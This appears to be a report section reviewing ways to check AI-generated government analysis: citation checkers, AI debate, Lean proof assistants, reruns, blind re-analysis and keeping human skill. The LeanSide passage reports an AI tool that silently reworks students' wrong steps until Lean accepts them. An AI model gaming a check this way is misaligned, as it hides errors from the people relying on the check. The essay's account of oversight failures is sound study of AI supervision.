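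Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They follow wrong advice, and when they overrule the algorithm they often make the decision worse. He also argues that the policies do harm by reassuring the public about a faulty system and shifting the blame from the leaders who bought it to the staff who use it. In terms of the inequality, blame raises the reviewer's stake in finding an error but gives her no extra time or skill to find it.

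Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change them.

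Most of Green's evidence concerns risk scores and predates the current language models. He also cites an exception, in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. It would therefore be too strong to say that human review never works, and his proposal doesn't depend on that claim. He wants agencies, before they use an algorithm, to publish evidence that it improves decisions and that the planned human review works, and to get public approval.

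Defenders of AI analysis can reply that institutions have always relied on instruments and models that no single person understands. Hardwig's physicists depended on equipment that neither they nor the theorists could have built. Probably no one at ECMWF could explain every line of its physics-based weather model, but forecasters have good reason to trust it because they have scored its forecasts for decades. On this view, a ministry should care much more about how often a system is wrong than about whether anyone can explain how it works.

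This is a good answer to the complaint that AI models are black boxes, and it is compatible with Green's proposal, which also requires evidence before use. It doesn't fully answer Messeri and Crockett, because testing a model's answers can't reveal the questions that researchers have stopped asking. It also works only if somebody has done the tests. English courts presumed that the Post Office's Horizon system was reliable, and convicted people based on its figures.

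For much policy analysis, the necessary tests would take too long. If a system made an error in 1% of its estimates, it would get 300 in a row right only about 5% of the time, so a ministry needs roughly 300 correct estimates in a row before it can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below 1%. A weather service can score more forecasts than that in a day, though not all of them are independent. A ministry that produces 50 cost estimates a year would need six years to collect 300, plus the time for each policy's real cost to emerge. By then it would almost certainly be using a different model.

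## Tests of methods that help people check machine-made claims

A ministry that can't wait years for outcomes has to check its AI-generated analysis claim by claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes two error rates for such a check: how often it passes a false claim, and how often people carry it out wrongly. For example, looking up a cited study in a catalogue won't reveal that the analysis misdescribes it, however careful the clerk is. A hurried clerk may also mistake a similar title for the right one, and training can reduce only this second kind of error.

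### Checking that a source exists

Reference-checking software extracts each reference from a document, identifies its title and other details, and searches publication databases for a match, as *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) describes. Requiring an exact match would reject genuine citations with misspelled titles or missing subtitles, but a loose match can accept invented ones. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), researchers first accepted any title at least 80% similar to a real one, and 24 invented citations passed. When they raised the threshold to 90%, only 8 passed, but the number of genuine citations wrongly rejected rose from 1 to 3.

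Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five tools on 104 references they had checked by hand, of which 71 were sound and 33 were invented or otherwise faulty.

| Tool | Faulty references missed (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

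The two tools that missed the fewest bad references also flagged about half of the sound ones. In a briefing with 60 references, one of them invented, RefChecker would probably flag the invented one along with about 30 genuine ones. At five minutes per look-up, a clerk would need about two and a half hours to check the flagged references, compared with five hours for the whole list. That is a useful saving of time, but a flag alone is not grounds for accusing an author.

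The test was small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document. HalluCiteChecker searches only three databases, which mostly cover computing and related sciences, so its results would depend heavily on a document's subject. The tools would probably raise more false alarms on policy documents, because these also cite court rulings, statutes and government reports, which databases of research papers cover poorly.

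*Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that another tool, tested on a harder set, flagged 94 of 100 invented citations that had passed peer review at NeurIPS 2025. Most had a plausible title but authors who didn't match any real paper. The six it missed each resembled a real paper in both title and authors. The set contained no genuine citations, so the test doesn't measure how often the tool raises false alarms. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a language model with web search, rather than a person, rechecked 75 citations that software had classed as invented and judged 8 to be real.

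### Checking that the source supports the sentence

A reference can have correct details and still not support the claim it is cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gives the example of a real ophthalmology paper cited as evidence on how well a COVID-19 vaccine works. People made such errors long before language models. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies and estimated that 25% of the statements they covered misrepresented the cited source, and that 12% of all the statements did so seriously.

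*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) splits citation checking into three parts: whether the link works, whether the source is relevant, and whether it supports the claim. For example, a text might describe a Taylor series, a formula for approximating functions, as a finite sum and cite a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. The link works and the book is relevant, but it contradicts the claim. Software can test the link without AI, but a person or a model has to read the passage to notice the contradiction.

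Language models are only moderately good at checking whether sources support claims. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers judged claims from AI-written reports against excerpts from the cited sources. A language model's judgments matched theirs 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim, and 69% of the time on whether the claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the model accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. An office relying on the model would therefore have accepted about a quarter of all the claims against a careful reader's judgment. Unclear writing in the reports caused some of the disagreement. Without the claims from one system that confused the researchers, agreement rose to 81% on citations and 75% on full support.

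In *OpenBioRQ*, by contrast, two AI judges flagged more citations than the human reader did. The reader was not an expert, though, and may have accepted citations to papers that were on the right topic but didn't establish the claim.

Two checkers can agree on most cases and still flag mostly different ones as bad. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) ran three automatic checkers on 300 citations. Two of them gave the same verdict 92% of the time, but the published rates imply that one flagged 13 citations and the other 20, with only 5 in common. An office that reviewed one checker's list would have looked at mostly different citations from an office that reviewed the other's.

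Developers often test these checkers against another AI system, but agreement between the two doesn't show that either is right. *L-MARS* (2025), a study of legal question answering, set minimum levels of agreement in advance. Two language models from different companies reached the required level with each other, but agreement in a blinded human check of 65 items fell below it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* used an answer key produced by six language models, so a checker that shared their mistakes would score well. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports 88 to 94% agreement with human experts, but the experts saw the model's verdict and said whether they agreed with it. Anchoring may have raised that figure, as it probably did when officials corrected the transport department's consultation tool.

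Legal claims are especially hard to check because a ruling may support a point only by analogy or only within a certain scope. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that instructions tying the model's answer to the cited page improved recall but raised the false positive rate by 1 to 25 percentage points.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* adds a third question for health information, which is whether the source is adequate for the intended use. Even a perfect check of whether a source supports a claim leaves this question open. A briefing could report the school breakfast trial exactly and still be wrong to base a national programme on it. A citation checker also can't find studies the briefing leaves out.

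### Debate between AI systems

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person judges which is right. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone, but the method works only if refuting a lie is easier than defending it.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether AI debate helps people judge disputed claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The 121 claims were true-or-false statements that experts had checked against journal articles, such as that homemade masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Participants first recorded a verdict and their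 confidence in it. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides over three rounds, or a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for one side. The researchers assigned the adviser's side at random, so it was right about half the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with new participants (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft.

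| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | 84.8% → 90.4% | Not tested |

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate helped both groups. It outperformed the single adviser by 15 points among people with mainstream views and by 5 points among sceptics, though the 5-point difference could be due to chance. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds climate claims and reports that debate led by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

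Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, but it was still not a good guide to whether they were right. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after the single adviser. A person who answered "50% sure" every time would score 0.25.

The single adviser in this comparison argued for the wrong answer half the time, which makes it look worse than most AI systems would in an office. Rahman's figures allow a rough correction. Judges were right in about 84% of the sessions in which the adviser argued for the truth and about 37% of those in which it argued for the falsehood. If they treated an adviser that was right 90% of the time in the same way, they would be right in about 79% of cases, compared with 70% with debate. On these numbers, debate gives better results only when the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time.

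Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested the more realistic case in which participants are told that the AI is usually right but not always. In the first study, 192 people answered hard questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. An official who searches the web for support for a claim may therefore come to trust it more without having properly checked it.

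The experiment by Carro and colleagues supports debate, but less firmly than its title suggests. The debate judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is unlikely to be chance. But they started below the 50% expected from guessing, so even random answers after the debate would have looked like progress. The percentages imply groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for the single adviser. With groups this small, chance could easily explain both the gap between 57.6% and 50% and the 9-point gap between the two groups.

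In the researchers' most practical result, accuracy rose from 46% to 65% when they combined several judges' individual verdicts after a debate and gave more weight to confident judges. Letting the judges discuss the question afterwards did not raise accuracy further. A department that tries debate should therefore collect separate written verdicts before the judges meet.

Debate did not consistently help AI judges, who were correct about 85% of the time before any debate, far more often than people were after one. For those questions, asking the AI would have worked better than having people judge a debate. Researchers can hardly avoid this problem, because they need questions with known answers to score the judges, while debate is meant for questions on which nobody yet knows whether to trust the machine.

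Other tests have gone badly. Elasky and Nakasako let the debaters choose their own answers to coding and reasoning problems instead of assigning one of them the correct answer. Debate did worse than a single adviser in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and they did as well or better when they saw the answers without the arguments. Policy questions are prone to this failure. If two copies of a model both assume that every eligible family will claim a new benefit, they can argue at length about administrative costs and never question that assumption, which is the larger mistake.

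### Proof assistants

A proof assistant such as Lean is the strongest checking method here, but it works for only a few claims. Its kernel, a small program, verifies every step of a proof, so readers don't have to trust the AI system that wrote it. This makes Lean especially important for results like OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

Lean's kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of a standard theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, reaches a maximum. The formal version should state that one point has a value at least as high as every other point. If a language model reverses the order of "one point" and "every point", the statement means only that for every point there is some point with a value at least as high. That is true of any function, because each point can be matched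 with itself. Lean would certify a proof of this statement, but the proof wouldn't show that the function reaches a maximum.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, accepts a translation that changes the meaning of the original statement. The paper's system, built on GPT-5.2, translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, which accepted 198 of the translations as well formed. Two AI judges rejected 67 of those for changing the meaning. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the rejections, which is more than a quarter of the translations Lean had accepted.

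Newer models seem to translate much better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, and a further review attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to mistranslation. But Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review, so it helped judge its own work. The researchers had first found that the review method agreed well with human verdicts on 69 rejected translations, but an older system had produced those translations.

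*LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts found that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). Mistranslating an incorrect step does more harm because it can hide the student's error. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and Lean couldn't process the translation. The tool then kept adjusting the step until Lean accepted it, which corrected the mistake instead of reporting it.

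*Beyond Correctness* (2026) found cruder failures, in which Lean accepted files even though a key definition was just "true" or half of the theorem was missing. It concludes that no automatic test can replace a person who compares the formal statement with the original.

Little policy analysis is formal enough to be checked by proof, but benefit rules sometimes are. An agency could in principle prove that its payment software follows a formal version of the rules, but a lawyer would still have to confirm that the formal version matches the statute. Engineers had a similar problem when they verified seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), they had to revise the formal specification many times to make it match what they wanted the software to do.

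### Reruns and blind re-analysis

Most official figures come from data and code, so a second team can check them by running the code on the same data again. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) describes this check as testing whether the original data reproduce a paper's main findings. The check exposes figures that someone copied wrongly, edited by hand or made up. A ministry can make this check possible by having its language model write a program that calculates an estimate, instead of asking the model for the estimate. Anyone can then rerun the program, even after the ministry has replaced the model.

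Reruns take a lot of work. *PaperRepro* (2026) cites a project in which 347 researchers reproduced 110 social science papers, about three people for each paper, and a psychology project that needed more than five years to repeat 100 studies. AI agents could reduce this work, and several groups are building them, but the results so far are mixed. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) cites a large exercise in which Brodeur and colleagues compared human, AI-assisted and AI-led teams, and it treats the performance of the AI-led teams as a limitation to overcome.

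Running the same code again repeats its assumptions. If the code assumes that 60% of eligible families will claim a benefit, so will every rerun. A second team that writes its own code from a description of the method has to decide how to treat missing values and whom to exclude, and those decisions may change its result. The differences show which choices the first result depends on.

Blind re-analysis goes further by giving a second analyst the question and the data but not the first answer, so that answer can't influence hers. Medicine has long used a similar check. In Britain's breast screening programme, two people read each mammogram, although the second reader sometimes knows the first one's opinion. The closest example in government is the transport department's blind test of its consultation tool. The tool scored much lower in that test than in the pilots, where people corrected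 its output.

A full second analysis costs about as much as the first, so a ministry could afford to redo only a random sample of its briefings. Suppose an office produces 200 briefings a year with AI and has 20 of them redone by analysts who have not seen the originals. If 5% of all the briefings contain a serious error, the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one in the first year and a 95% chance over three years. The office would learn only slowly how reliable its system is, and the other 180 briefings each year would get no extra check. The second analyst should not use the language model that produced the first version. When the two versions disagree, somebody has to work out which is wrong.

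### Practices that maintain human skill

Checks that require expertise stop working if the institution loses its experts. Airlines faced this problem decades ago with autopilots, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. A ministry could likewise have analysts do some of their work without AI. The fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres is a reason to try this, but we can't tell from that study how much unaided practice would be enough, and evidence from aviation and colonoscopy may not apply to work as different as tax analysis.

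The practice of recording one's own judgement before seeing the machine's comes mainly from medicine, where pathology experts who did so seldom gave up a right answer. The debate experiments are less encouraging. All of Rahman's judges first wrote down a verdict and their level of confidence. In 140 sessions, judges who began with the right answer then heard a single adviser argue for the wrong one, and in half of those sessions they changed their minds. Because every judge recorded a verdict first, the experiment doesn't show whether doing so helped. But an office that keeps the first verdicts can count how often its reviewers correct the AI and how often they abandon a right answer after seeing the AI's.

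The last practice is to keep using a second method, as weather services do with their physics-based forecasts. For a cost estimate, the second method can be a short spreadsheet. If 400,000 families would each receive £750 a year, a benefit costs £300 million a year. An AI estimate of £30 million would stand out, but an error of 10% would not. The spreadsheet is an independent check only if its figures come from somewhere other than the AI, and somebody must understand it well enough to defend it when the two estimates differ.

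| Method | Cost | Expertise required | Independence | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up whether sources exist | About five minutes per reference | Clerical | High with a library catalogue | Research papers |
| AI check of whether sources support claims | Low, plus reading time for doubtful cases | Subject knowledge for those cases | Low if another language model wrote the text | AI-written reports, law |
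| AI debate | About 11 minutes per claim for each judge | Little | Low if both debaters are the same model | Disputed claims about health, climate and technology |
| Proof assistant | High unless AI writes the formal proof | Mathematics and formal logic | Very high for the proof, none for the statement | Mathematics |
| Rerun of the same code | About three researchers per paper in one project | Statistics and programming | High for slips, none for assumptions | Social science |
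| Blind re-analysis | About as much as the original | The same as the original | High if the analyst avoids the same model | Government consultations, medicine |
| Own judgement first | Minutes for a rough view | The reviewer's own | Moderate, since people can still give way | Medicine |
| Regular work without AI | The time AI would have saved | The analyst's own, which practice maintains | High | Borrowed from aviation |
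| Second method in service | Upkeep and trained staff | Enough to run and defend it | High with separate data and assumptions | Weather forecasting |

Of the tests in the table, only the transport department's used a government's own policy work. Journalists have run a reference checker on submissions to Australia's parliament, but they didn't measure how many invented references it missed. Tests of debate have come closest to policy questions, using claims with known answers and members of the public as judges. The three practices for maintaining skill are based on experience in other professions, so a ministry that adopts them should treat them as trials.

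An office can combine blind re-analysis with regular work without AI. If AI saves 12 hours on each of 200 briefings, redoing a random 20 by hand uses up 240 of the 2,400 hours saved. The office then has an estimate of its system's error rate, and its analysts have recently done the work themselves. The analysts shouldn't know in advance which briefings the office will compare, or they may take more care over those.
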